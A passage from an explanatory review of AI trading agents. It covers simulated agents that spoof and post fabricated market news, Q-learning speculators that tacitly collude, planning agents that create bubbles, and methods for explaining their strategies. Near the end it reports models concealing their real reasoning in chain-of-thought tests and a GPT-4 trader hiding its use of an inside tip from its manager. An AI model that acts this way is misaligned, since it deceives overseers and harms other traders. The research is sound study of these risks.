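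The posts went into a simulated feed alongside posts that a language model had written from historical orders. One other trader read a sample of the feed about once a minute, used a second language model to classify each post as positive, neutral or negative, and traded on the overall sentiment. Both traders sent their orders into a replay of real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one fund.

The agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, with no term for the posts or their effect. But Byrd had made setting the posts' tone one of the agent's actions, so the agent only had to learn when a cheerful or gloomy post would help its own trades.

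The agent's average profit rose by roughly 50 per cent, from about $533 a day without posts to $803 with them, and it rose for seven of the nine securities. The other trader's losses grew by 14 per cent. But results varied so much between runs that the $270 increase is only about 1.4 standard errors if the runs were independent. The comparison may be more precise than that because both sets of runs used the same days, but the increase could still be due to chance. Byrd also measured these results on the agent's training data. In an earlier test without posts or the other trader, the agent's profit fell from several hundred dollars on the training data to about $20 on new data.

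The agent chose only the tone of its posts, and the language model made up the details. One post reported the sale of 10,000 shares that nobody had sold around that time, and accused other traders of a pump and dump.

### Are simulated traders too easy to fool?

A natural objection is that these agents learned to manipulate trading programs that nobody would run with real money. Byrd's fast traders kept following the order book even though each lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, and a real firm would have switched them off. The program that read the social media posts treated them all as true. In Mizuta's market, traders could give the recent trend a weight as high as 100 but the share's underlying value a weight of at most 1, which made it easy to push them into buying or selling together.

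Competition from honest traders also makes spoofing harder. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated markets in which a market maker posted its orders close to the share's estimated value or further away. They built the misleading bid into the spoofer's behaviour, so their learning agent chose only its selling price. Spoofing was much less profitable when the market maker's offers were close to the estimated value, because buyers took those cheaper offers first. The best selling price for one of their spoofers was 140 ticks above the estimated value in the least liquid market, but only 10 ticks above in the most liquid.

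On the other hand, spoofers have fooled real traders. Gu and colleagues cite Navinder Singh Sarao, who placed $200 million of orders betting that prices would fall, changed or cancelled them 19,000 times, and made $40 million. Real trading programs also use the information that spoofers distort. The Dutch high-frequency firms that AFM questioned in 2022 forecast prices mainly from the order book. However, their forecasts use hundreds of inputs, so a false signal in one input may not change the result.

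The best evidence on this point comes from *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, which uses Nasdaq data from April 2023. When there were many more bids than offers at the best prices for Apple shares, market orders to buy arrived about nine times as often as when offers outnumbered bids. An offer to sell at the best price then had a 19 per cent chance of trading within a second, compared with 13 per cent when bids and offers were roughly balanced. A trader who wants to sell can therefore benefit from making the bid side look larger.

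They then worked out the best strategy for a market maker that earns the spread and pays a penalty for holding inventory. It could post a small or a large order on either side, trade immediately, or wait. Posting a large bid and then a small offer can be spoofing, although no single action is. For every stock they examined, the best strategy included such sequences over some range of the inventory penalty. Spoofing was more common when the penalty was low, because the market maker then lost less if its large order was filled. It became less attractive as the spread narrowed.

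This result doesn't depend on a particular simulated victim or learning method. Any algorithm that finds the best strategy in their model will spoof under those conditions, and two such algorithms can even learn to coordinate their spoofing. But the main model assumes that a large order always tilts the order book and that other traders respond as they did in the data, where most large orders were presumably genuine. If traders can tell some fake orders from real ones, for example because the fake ones vanish quickly, spoofing would work less well than the data suggest. Cartea and colleagues relax the first assumption and find that their conditions still hold if a large order has a meaningful chance of tilting the book.

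Price reactions in real markets also depend on details that the simulators leave out. Byrd tested a hand-written spoofer with bids at several distances from the best price, and it did equally well at each. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found in data from cryptocurrency exchanges that this distance affects how prices respond, which an agent trained in Byrd's market would not learn.

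The objection therefore casts more doubt on the size of the simulated profits than on the idea that manipulation can be profitable. The profits in Byrd's market are almost no guide to what a spoofer could earn on Nasdaq, but the reaction that the agent exploited exists there too. An agent that learned only from live trading would still have to detect that reaction among much larger random price moves, as the DDPG agent had to at realistic volatility.

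Training an agent against simulated traders that are easily misled can also cause harm on a real exchange. If the agent learned to post misleading bids in the simulator, it may keep using that strategy on the exchange, even if real traders ignore the bids and the strategy loses money.

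## Can several agents collude without communicating?

Rivals collude when they compete less hard than they could so that all of them earn more. A cartel normally needs meetings or messages, but economists have long recognised tacit collusion, in which competitors hold back without any agreement or contact. In simulations, trading agents have learned to collude in this way, although each pursued only its own profit and could not send messages. Agents in some simulations punished one another for trading too much, while those in others held back because they had all made the same mistake in learning.

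### Why holding back can pay

Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its current price. They buy at the same moment, in lots of 100 shares, and each lot raises the price that both of them pay by one cent. A speculator who buys x lots then earns, in euros:

profit = x × (12 − total lots bought by both)

| | Lots bought | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 and 4 | €16 each |
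| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 3 and 3 | €18 each |
| One cheats | 4.5 and 3 | €20.25 for the cheat, €13.50 for the other |

If they met only once, neither could trust the other to stop at 3 lots, and they would end up buying 4 each. Repetition changes this. Suppose they play the same game every day with a new share, and each holds back until the other cheats, then competes for ever. Cheating gains €2.25 once and costs €2 on every later day. With a discount factor of γ, holding back is at least as good as cheating if:

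18 / (1 − γ) ≥ 20.25 + 16γ / (1 − γ)

This is true when γ is at least 2.25/4.25, or about 0.53. A shorter punishment requires more patience. If the speculators compete for only two days and then forgive, γ must be at least 0.67. A single day of punishment never deters cheating, because it costs the cheat less than €2.25.

The speculators also have to detect cheating, and on an anonymous exchange they see only the price. A speculator who cheats by buying 4.5 lots raises the price by 7.5 cents instead of 6, but noise traders move the price too. Suppose each speculator starts punishing whenever the price rises by more than 7 cents. If noise moves the price with a standard deviation of half a cent, punishment starts 84 per cent of the time when someone cheats and 2 per cent of the time when no one does. If the standard deviation is 5 cents, the figures are 54 and 42 per cent. Cheating then makes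 punishment only slightly more likely, so the threat is too weak to deter cheating.

### A market of learning speculators

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether agents could learn such a strategy by themselves. They used plain Q-learning, with a table instead of a neural network.

In each period of their simulation, a new asset trades once, pays out its value and expires, like an option on its last day. The speculators know the value exactly but not what the noise traders will order. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset, buying when its price is below its long-run average value and selling when the price is above it. A market maker sees the speculators' and noise traders' orders only as a combined total. It uses what it has learned from the last 10,000 periods to set a price that keeps both its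 inventory and its pricing errors small.

| Feature | Setting |
|---|---|
| Learning agents | 2, with further tests of up to 9 |
| What each agent observes | Last price (31 levels), last value (10 levels), current value (10 levels) |
| Actions | 15 order sizes |
| Size of each agent's table | 3,100 states × 15 actions = 46,500 entries |
| Learning rate and discount factor | 0.01 and 0.95 |
| Length of training | Until no agent's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods |
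| Repetitions | 1,000 sessions for each experiment |

They scored the agents' profits against two benchmarks:

score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and a score of 1 means a perfect cartel. With little noise and many investors who ignored news, the average score was about 0.75. Profits were then only about 10 per cent higher than under competition, because two speculators have little to gain from a cartel. Even in the simplified game, a cartel adds just 12.5 per cent.

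The score fell as noise increased, then rose again when noise became very large. It also tended to fall as the number of agents grew, though in the low-noise market it began to fall only at four agents.

Collusion left the price further from the asset's value, because the speculators' knowledge reaches the price through their orders, and those orders became smaller. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by dividing the variance of the speculators' combined orders by the variance of the noise traders' orders. In the simplified game, if the two speculators bought 3.5 lots each, their collusion score would be 0.75 and informativeness would be about 23 per cent lower than under competition. The simulated market also became less liquid, in the sense that an extra order from noise traders left the market maker with more inventory.

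In the low-noise market, the investors who ignored news paid for almost all of the agents' profits. Each agent earned about 54 units per period, and these investors lost about 108. The agents' profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level, so competing speculators would have taken roughly 98 of those 108 units, and collusion added only about 10. In the high-noise market the agents earned about the same, with 88 units coming from these investors and 20 from noise traders.

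### Punishment that nobody programmed

When noise was low, the agents learned something very close to the price-trigger strategy in the simplified game. They placed small orders when the last price had moved moderately and large orders when it had moved a lot.

The agents learned this through trial and error, without reasoning about each other. Early in training, they all chose order sizes mostly at random. Large orders earn the most against a rival that chooses at random, so each agent came to prefer them. As exploration declined, the agents repeatedly faced each other's large orders and lowered their estimates of what large orders were worth.

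After enough disappointing results, the agents began to rate small orders higher in states where the last price had moved only moderately. Once both chose small orders there, the next price also moved moderately, which returned them to the same kind of state and further raised their estimates for small orders. After a large price move, however, each agent was likely to face another large order, so its best reply was still a large order, and the punishment consists only of this reply.

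Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by disturbing agents that had finished training. In one test they forced an agent to trade more than usual for one period. It earned more in that period and its rival earned less. In the next period both agents traded aggressively and did worse than usual.

In another test, they left the agents alone and moved the price with an unexpected order from noise traders. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of an agent's typical order caused no reaction on average. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all caused aggressive trading of similar strength, as expected if the agents respond to a threshold. The reaction was much weaker one period later. Like simple price-trigger strategies, the agents punish traders that have done nothing wrong when noise moves the price.

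The most convincing test removed the last price from what the agents could observe, and their score fell to zero. The rewards, the rivals and the available orders were unchanged, so the extra profit must have depended on reacting to past prices.

This mechanism requires very little noise trading. Price-trigger strategies were dominant only while the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders was below about 3 units, while the study's equations imply that an agent's typical order was a little over 100 units. In a real market, orders from everyone else would usually be far larger than those of two speculators.

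### A mistake that benefits everyone who makes it

In noisy markets the agents also held back, but for a different reason. If a rival buys 3 lots in the simplified game, buying 4 lots earns €20 on average and buying 3 earns €18. But if noise traders push the price up by a further 5 cents, the larger order earns nothing, while the smaller one still earns €3.

A run of such bad luck might lower the agent's estimate for the larger order to €16. The agent would then switch to the smaller order and rarely try the larger one again, so the estimate would stay too low. If a run of good luck raised the estimate to €24, the agent would keep placing large orders, and further experience would bring the estimate back towards €20.

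An agent can therefore permanently abandon a good action after bad luck, but it corrects the overestimates that good luck causes. This affects large orders more because noise has a greater effect on their profits. Dou and colleagues call the result over-pruning and describe it as collusion through "artificial stupidity". Each agent behaves as if it were risk-averse, although its reward doesn't penalize risk. An agent that made this mistake alone would lose money to its rivals, but they all profit when they all make it.

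The same bias appeared when few investors ignored news, even with little noise trading. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from orders, so speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know. As a result, price movements mostly reflect noise. Dou and colleagues prove that no price-trigger strategy can sustain collusion under these conditions.

The two mechanisms respond differently to the same changes, which gives further evidence that they are distinct:

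| Change | Agents that punish through the price | Agents with the learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| One agent trades too much for one period | Both trade aggressively in the next | The other agent does not react |
| Noise increases | Score falls | Score rises |
| Agents give more weight to future profit | Score rises | Little effect |

Other work offers some support for the learning bias. In slides responding to the study, also titled *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Yang points out that Q-learning agents have favoured safe choices elsewhere too. One example is work by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, whose market-making agents did not undercut one another's prices.

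### What the order sizes leave open

The profit score alone is weak evidence of collusion, because the researchers let the agents choose only from a narrow range of order sizes. The 15 sizes ran from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one, which in the simplified game would be from 2.9 to 4.1 lots. Two agents that learned nothing and picked sizes from this range at random would earn €17.36 each on average. That is a score of 0.68, which would put their profits closer to the cartel level than to the competitive level.

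In the low-noise market, the agents had the same range of orders in the test without past prices and ended up competing, so the range did not force them to collude.

The answer for noisy markets is less complete. A score that rises with noise fits a growing bias against large orders, but it would also fit agents that choose more randomly because they cannot learn much. Profits help a little to distinguish the two explanations. In the noisiest market for which Dou and colleagues report profits, each agent earned about 54.5. Their equations imply about 53 for random choice and 55 for a perfect cartel, so the agents seem to have leaned towards small orders. A wider range of order sizes would make the difference easier to see.

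The range also excluded the most profitable way to cheat, which is to buy 4.5 lots when the rival buys 3. This probably matters less, since buying 4.1 lots would earn €20.09, almost as much as the €20.25 from 4.5.

### Agents that plan ahead

The agents in these experiments had no model of how a market develops. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a second study by the same three economists, used coupled Q-learning, the version that can plan ahead. Its market contains several informed speculators, investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to correct it.

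The planning agents learned to create bubbles together. Suppose good news raises an asset's value from €100 to €101. The agents all buy aggressively at the same time, pushing the price above €101. The trend-following investors see the rise and buy too, which might take the price to €103. The agents then sell to them, and the price falls back towards €101. Goldstein, who wrote about these studies in a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, explains that the agents profit from both the rise and the fall at the followers' expense. They can also do the reverse after bad news and push the price too low.

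This is harder to coordinate than holding back. At €103, every agent has an incentive to sell before the others. If two agents sold gradually, each might receive an average of €102 a share. If one sold everything first, it might receive €102.60 and leave the other with €101.40. A plan that suited both agents at the start may therefore suit neither once the bubble has formed, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

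Punishment is also weak if no large bubble forms, so it is hard to discipline an agent that failed to join in. Dou says the agents overcame both obstacles with rules that combine several price triggers. Goldstein likewise sees some resemblance to the simpler price-trigger strategies but says that sustaining a bubble requires more. Simulated agents that reacted without planning did not follow the same price path.

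Mizuta's program, described in the previous section, had already learned to exploit trend followers by itself. The new result is that several agents can do this together even though each has a reason to sell early. But they need enough trend followers, and the destabilising strategies appeared when trend following was strong. If trend followers learned from their losses and stopped, the agents would have nobody to sell to at the inflated price.

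Goldstein considers such behaviour potentially more damaging than the collusion in the earlier study, because it makes prices volatile as well as less informative.

### Is "collusion" the right word?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word "collusion". He counts 322 uses of it and its variants in the study's 44 pages, and argues that it means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing. He asks how there can be such an agreement when the researchers themselves deny any "agreement, communication, or intent".

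Brown's title suggests that the behaviour is ordinary, and some restraint certainly is. A speculator who knows that its orders move the price will limit them even if it has never thought about its rivals' reactions. In the simplified game, competing speculators stop at 4 lots each, although every extra lot up to a total of 12 would still cost no more than the shares are worth. The further step from 4 lots to 3 needs explaining, because it benefits a speculator only if the other takes it too.

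Economists have long used "collusion" in a sense that does not require an agreement. Dou and colleagues define it by two features: the agents earn more than they would under competition, and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Brown's disagreement with Dou and colleagues over agents that punish through the price is mainly about vocabulary. Each of these agents' restraint depends on the other's, and a lapse makes both trade aggressively. A later section discusses whether the law should treat this like an agreement.

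His objection is stronger for the noisy markets. Agents there do not respond to what others have done, even if a rival begins to trade more. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that this might not count as collusion in the terminology of Calvano and colleagues, whose 2020 study of pricing algorithms is a model for theirs. They include this behaviour, which "shared undertrading" would describe more plainly, because it has much the same effect on profits and prices.

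The distinction matters because a remedy for one mechanism can worsen the other. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an agent's memory or complexity might stop it from punishing rivals but could strengthen the learning bias. An exchange or regulator that saw only unusually high profits would not know which mechanism had produced them.

### From the simulator to a real market

Yang asks whether traders would train an agent for so long before using it. If an agent made one decision a second during regular US stock-market hours, 20 million periods would take more than three years and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms don't have to do the training in live markets. Hedge funds often train execution agents in simulated markets first, and the longest experiments in the study took no more than about six hours on 400 processor cores.

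That reply addresses how much the agents practise but not who they practise against. The agents in the study learned side by side, so each adapted to the rival it would later face. A trading firm can simulate its competitors, but it would not normally have their actual agents. Its own agent might learn to hold back with a simulated partner and then meet a real one that never holds back, or that reacts to a different price. If the agents kept learning after they met, they might adapt to each other, but they would need live experience to do so.

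Yang also doubts that conditions stay the same for long enough. In the simulation, the number of traders, the range of values and the amount of noise stay fixed throughout training. In a real market all three can change within a day, and the study shows how much this matters. The last price would be much less informative in a busy market to agents that had learned to punish in a quiet one.

Another doubt is that the two agents are too alike. In an earlier version of their study, Dou and colleagues called the use of identical algorithms "instrumental, though not necessary" for collusion. They also argued that real agents may be alike, since firms may build on similar underlying models or buy from the same supplier. They suggested that better algorithms might not spread even where firms have a choice, because if one firm gained an advantage by upgrading, its rivals would follow and competition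 would remove everyone's profits.

To test this, they let the agents choose how sophisticated their own learning would be. The agents often settled on less advanced methods, although any one of them could have earned more by upgrading alone. Trading firms probably would not do the same. People choose a firm's algorithms, and a firm that discovers its rivals are trading too timidly has a strong reason to build a better one.

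Goldstein is more confident that the results carry over. People may behave differently in a laboratory because they know they are in an experiment, and experiments on software avoid this problem. But the results may still not carry over if the simulated market differs from the real one.

Direct evidence from real markets is hard to get. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders rely on which algorithms, so they cannot easily connect high profits or sluggish prices with learning agents. According to Dou and colleagues, Gary Gensler said as chair of the SEC that machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behaviour without human input. But machines can also behave alike for other reasons, such as responding in the same way to the same news.

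Yang finds it encouraging that the agents, which had no knowledge of economics, behaved much as the theory of tacit collusion predicts, because policies based on that theory may then remain largely valid. Yang is less sure that the agents "truly" learned the theory's principles. Whether they did may not matter much to other traders while market conditions stay the same. It would matter if conditions changed, because a speculator who understood why punishment worked could adjust its threshold, while the agents would have to learn a new one from experience.

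### Would deep networks collude too?

Dou and colleagues leave deep reinforcement learning to future work, so their results do not show whether agents with neural networks would behave the same way. Deep networks could make punishment through the price easier to learn. Collusion of this kind became stronger when the researchers gave their agents more information, such as a longer history of prices or past order flows, and a network can handle far more of this information than a table can.

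The learning bias might weaken, because a network that learns from orders of 3.9 lots also changes its estimate for 4 lots. This could correct some of the errors that a few unlucky trades would leave in a table. In the earlier version of their study, Dou and colleagues accept that more advanced algorithms could disrupt collusion that rests on biased learning.

Deep agents do not always gain from learning together. The five that Gufler and colleagues trained in the same market lost money, but their task was too different from this one to settle the question. A closer test would be to train deep agents separately, put them in the same market and force one to trade too much for a single period. If the others responded with larger orders and later returned to smaller ones, that would be good evidence that agents from different firms could learn to punish one another for trading too much.

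## Why is the strategy hard to read, and what can explanation methods recover?

Dou and colleagues could read every number in their simulated speculators' Q-tables but still had to run experiments to find out how the agents colluded. A neural network is harder to read than a table. Explanation methods can recover parts of a learned strategy, such as which inputs mattered or what would have changed an order. They do not yet reliably provide a legible rationale, which explains why a system made a trade in terms that a person can follow and check against the system's behaviour.

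### Where the opacity comes from

Training spreads a strategy over many weights. In the small network described earlier, each of the 400 inputs feeds all 100 units in the first layer. The size of the best bid therefore enters the network through 100 weights, and each unit combines it with the other 399 inputs. Training adjusts all the weights together to raise the reward, without confining each part of the strategy to particular weights.

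The inputs may have no everyday meaning either. A lender's model might use income and debt, which a borrower can discuss, but many of the Dutch trading firms' inputs were near-copies of one another. A correct explanation might be that an agent sold because the imbalance over the last 10 microseconds was lower than over the last 20, but few people could judge whether that was a good reason to sell.

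An agent may also choose an action for its effect many steps later. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last, so a purchase at step 3 made sense only because of the sale 18 steps later. The network contains no written plan linking the two. In a deep Q-network, a value of 4.35 for buying combines everything that might follow into one number, which would be the same whether the gain came from good news, a cheaper exit or another trader's mistake.

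Even a readable table may not reveal the strategy it implements. The table of Byrd's spoofing agent had at most 768 entries, few enough for a person to read them all. Each entry gives the value of a single action, such as buying or cancelling a bid, and looks innocent by itself. Whether these actions amount to spoofing depends on the order in which the states occur, which depends in turn on how other traders react, and the table doesn't contain those reactions.

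### Dividing an output among the inputs

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs to show which ones mattered. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) adapts Shapley values to reinforcement learning.

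The idea is to give the model its inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the output, and average the changes over every possible order of the inputs. As a formula:

share of input i = sum over all sets C without i of [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C and i) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, |C| is the number of inputs in the set C, and v(C) is the model's output when it is given only those inputs. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

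Suppose an agent's score for buying depends on the order imbalance and the recent return. The table shows two agents that give the same score when both inputs are available.

| What the agent knows | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0 | 0 |
| Order imbalance alone | 2 | 6 |
| Recent return alone | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

For agent A, if the imbalance comes first, it adds 2 and the return then adds 8. If the return comes first, it adds nothing and the imbalance then adds 10. Averaging over the two orders gives the imbalance a share of (2 + 10) / 2 = 6 and the return a share of (8 + 0) / 2 = 4. Shapley values always add up to the full difference between knowing all the inputs and knowing none, which here is 10.

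These shares don't show how agent A works. The imbalance alone produces a score of 2 and the return alone produces 0, so 8 of the 10 points come from the combination. Agent B adds 6 for the imbalance and 4 for the return, yet its shares are also 6 and 4. If the return data failed, agent A's score would drop to 2 and agent B's to 6, and nobody could predict that difference from the shares.

The calculation also has to leave out some inputs, but the model needs a value for every one. A common solution is to fill the gaps with values from past data. If the program draws the best bid from one moment and the lowest offer from another, the bid may be higher than the offer. The shares then partly describe how the network responds to order books that cannot exist. Because 400 inputs form more than 10¹²⁰ sets, the program can only sample a few of them.

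Users also have to decide what to explain. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and the agent's predictions of those outcomes, and argue that earlier work often confused them. For example, high volatility might raise the estimated values of buying and selling by the same large amount. Volatility would then account for much of the agent's predictions but have no effect on whether it buys or sells.

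### What attribution has found in trading agents

In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (October 2026) applied SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, to three types of trading agent. The agents traded three cryptocurrencies using hourly prices and could be fully invested, half invested or out of the market. Each type's reward combined risk-adjusted returns after costs with terms specific to that type.

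| Agent | Addition to the reward | Three most influential inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rational arbitrageur | Penalties for volatility and frequent trading | Fall from the 7-day high, returns of the other two currencies, time of day |
| Manipulator | Bonus for changing its position, with little weight on later rewards | Short-term volatility, time of day, current position |
| Herd-follower | Bonus for following recent price trends | 24-hour price trend, 4-hour price trend, time of day |

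The researchers rewarded the manipulator for rapid trading as a stand-in for front-running and wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity), so it did not discover manipulation itself. It could not have manipulated the market anyway, because its trades did not move prices and no other agent could react to them. The herd-follower's result is also unsurprising, since its reward formula included the price trend.

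The study therefore shows that attribution can recover a signal that researchers put into the reward. This is a useful check on the method, but it gives little evidence about whether SHAP could expose an agent that had learned to manipulate by itself. The manipulator's three inputs would look just as natural for an honest trader managing its position in a volatile market.

The rankings are also preliminary. Aldridge and colleagues report averages over five training runs in one passage and a single run per configuration in another. The test period was about 1,750 hours for each of the three currencies, and one version of the rational agent learned not to trade two of them at all.

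Rankings can also look alike for agents that trade differently. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) calculates separate Shapley values for the spread and the quantity that a market maker quotes on each side. The main influences were the number and average size of recent trades, the balance between buying and selling, and the time left. An agent trained to cope with errors in its model of the market had broadly similar rankings to an ordinary agent, but the level of its quotes differed.

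An input can matter to a strategy even if its share of the attribution is near zero. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) examined agents that execute orders in the same market. It used integrated gradients, which add up an output's sensitivity to each input as the inputs move from a reference point to their actual values. After the early part of training, inventory and time accounted for nearly all of the attribution, and the price had almost no influence. The study points out that this does not show that each agent traded as if it were alone. The agents learned side by side, so a rival's effect on an agent's rewards could have shaped that agent's schedule even if it later ignored the price.

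Another approach is to retrain the agent without some of its inputs. Cheridito and Weiss did this with their execution agent and found that its performance fell most without the order book volumes. They had expected recent order flow and price changes to matter more in markets with strategic traders, but volumes remained important there too. This method identifies which inputs an agent needs to learn a good strategy, but it doesn't explain any particular order, because the retrained agent may have learned a different strategy.

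### Fitting a simple model to the agent

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Researchers record what the agent does in many situations, then fit a short formula or a small decision tree to those records. The result is a readable rule that produces much the same trades as the agent.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, built a surrogate model to explain an agent that traded on order book data. The agent had learned its strategy with a large collection of decision trees instead of a neural network, and most of its many inputs had high scores on standard importance measures. The surrogate gave each input one weight and focused on decisions where the choice of action made a large difference to the expected reward.

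The surrogate reduced an unreadable strategy to a simple rule that any trader would recognise: buy when more volume is waiting at the best bid than at the best offer, and sell short when less is. The rule captured most of the agent's behaviour and made a profit in a test without trading costs, but it might well lose money once it had to pay the spread.

A formula with one weight per input cannot represent agent A in the earlier example. The best fit to its four scores, with each input counted as 1 if known and 0 if not, is:

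score = −2 + 6 × imbalance + 4 × return

The surrogate gives −2, 4, 2 and 8 instead of 0, 2, 0 and 10, so it is wrong by 2 every time. Its weights are again 6 and 4, so it would seem to confirm the Shapley values even though it misses the same combination.

A surrogate can also match an agent closely but miss the behaviour that matters most. If an agent sends 1,000 orders a day and four of them are misleading bids, a surrogate that gets only those four wrong still matches it on 99.6 per cent of orders. Anyone who relies on a surrogate should therefore check it on the agent's largest, rarest and most profitable trades as well as on average.

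### Changing something and running the agent again

A counterfactual test changes part of the situation and checks whether the agent acts differently. In the table above, removing the return lowers agent A's score from 10 to 2, and removing the imbalance lowers it to 0. The two drops add up to 18, more than the whole score, because part of the score depends on having both inputs.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used such tests on language models. One model misread a short piece of code in 26 out of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two quantities in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same, so the names had caused the error. An automated investigator found this cause by running a series of such edits. Each investigation typically cost one or two dollars.

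Tests that change one input at a time can miss a cause. Suppose an agent buys if either of two nearly identical imbalance measures is high. When both are high, lowering one alone leaves the order unchanged, so each appears irrelevant, even though lowering both would stop the purchase. With hundreds of overlapping inputs, the tester has to guess which ones to change together.

Testing a single order also reveals little about a strategy that depends on other traders' reactions. In a simulator, researchers can change an action and let the whole market continue from there. Dou and colleagues did this by forcing one speculator to trade too much, which exposed the punishment that was hard to see in the table. But such a result applies to a real market only if other traders there would react in the same way.

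### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine activations, the numbers that a network's units produce as it processes an input. They look for patterns that stand for something recognisable, such as a shortage of sellers, and try to trace the calculation from those patterns to the agent's order. This could in principle expose a signal that nobody thought to test.

Finance researchers have begun trying this on language models. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, describes work in which researchers linked a model's internal activity to concepts such as risk aversion, then steered the model by changing that activity. This requires access to the model's weights, which firms that rent a model from a supplier usually don't have.

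Finding a concept inside a network does not prove that it caused the decision. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that turn activations into readable descriptions. They asked another AI model to predict, with and without the tools, whether a given edit would change a language model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the predictions. The descriptions usually included both the feature and the behaviour, but they included the causal link between them in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where it existed. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a hidden behaviour into a model. A trading network may be easier to inspect because it is smaller, or harder because its inputs are not words.

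There may also be no single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs was 1. They tested two incompatible accounts of how it did so by altering values inside the network and checking whether the output changed as each account predicted. Both accounts passed perfectly, and each fitted several parts of the network. If this happens with so few units, a trading network with tens of thousands of weights could easily support several explanations of the same trade.

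Méloux and colleagues discuss the practical reply that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. A risk manager can accept two accounts of an agent if they predict the same orders in every situation, but not if they agree only in the situations tested so far. If an agent's inventory has always shrunk as time ran out, "it trades less when it holds less" and "it trades less near the end" fit its behaviour equally well. They make different predictions when the agent still holds a large position with a minute left.

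### Do language-model traders solve the problem?

Some trading agents use a language model, which can state its reasons in plain English. *TradingAgents* (2024) presents a system of specialised language-model agents that debate each trade, and claims that its decisions are far easier to explain than those of other deep-learning traders. The text is easier to read, but a language model is also a neural network, usually with billions of weights, and the reason it gives is another output, which may not match what produced the trade.

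Researchers can test this by adding a hint about the answer to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate account of its reasoning should include the hint. The AI company Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. When the models used a hint, it appeared in the chain of thought 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent of the time for DeepSeek R1.

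Later tests on other models found more openness about hints in the chain of thought, but much less in the final answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found that open-weight models acknowledged the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time in their chain of thought and 28.6 per cent in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4 per cent of these cases the model acknowledged the hint only in its chain of thought, and in 11.8 per cent it never acknowledged it. A firm that kept only the final explanations would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of these cases.

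These were quiz questions, and Anthropic notes that models may find it harder to leave out their real reasons when a task is difficult enough to require written reasoning. But training for profit could make them leave out those reasons more often. When Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint, the models chose those answers more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the test settings they admitted following the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. They often invented a justification for the wrong answer. Ren and colleagues raise a related concern about trading models trained with rewards, because the reward shapes the written reasoning along with the trades.

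The evidence from finance points the same way, though some of it is weaker. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small language models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences, and say whether each input would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. When the models also had to give an explanation, the effects they stated matched the direction found with SHAP for 29 to 57 per cent of the inputs, against 33 per cent for guessing. But the models were asked about each input's effect on the task, which they could answer sensibly without describing their own predictions.

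Ren and colleagues describe a clearer case, an experiment in which GPT-4 acted as a trader under pressure and received an inside tip. It used the tip in most runs, but usually concealed this in its reports to its manager.

A trade may be unacceptable even when the reason given for it is accurate. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) ran an experiment with 51 stocks in which language models generated justifications for large positions in shares that tend to move together, and a separate risk program had to cut those positions. The explanation for each share can be sensible without accounting for the risk that all of them fall at once.

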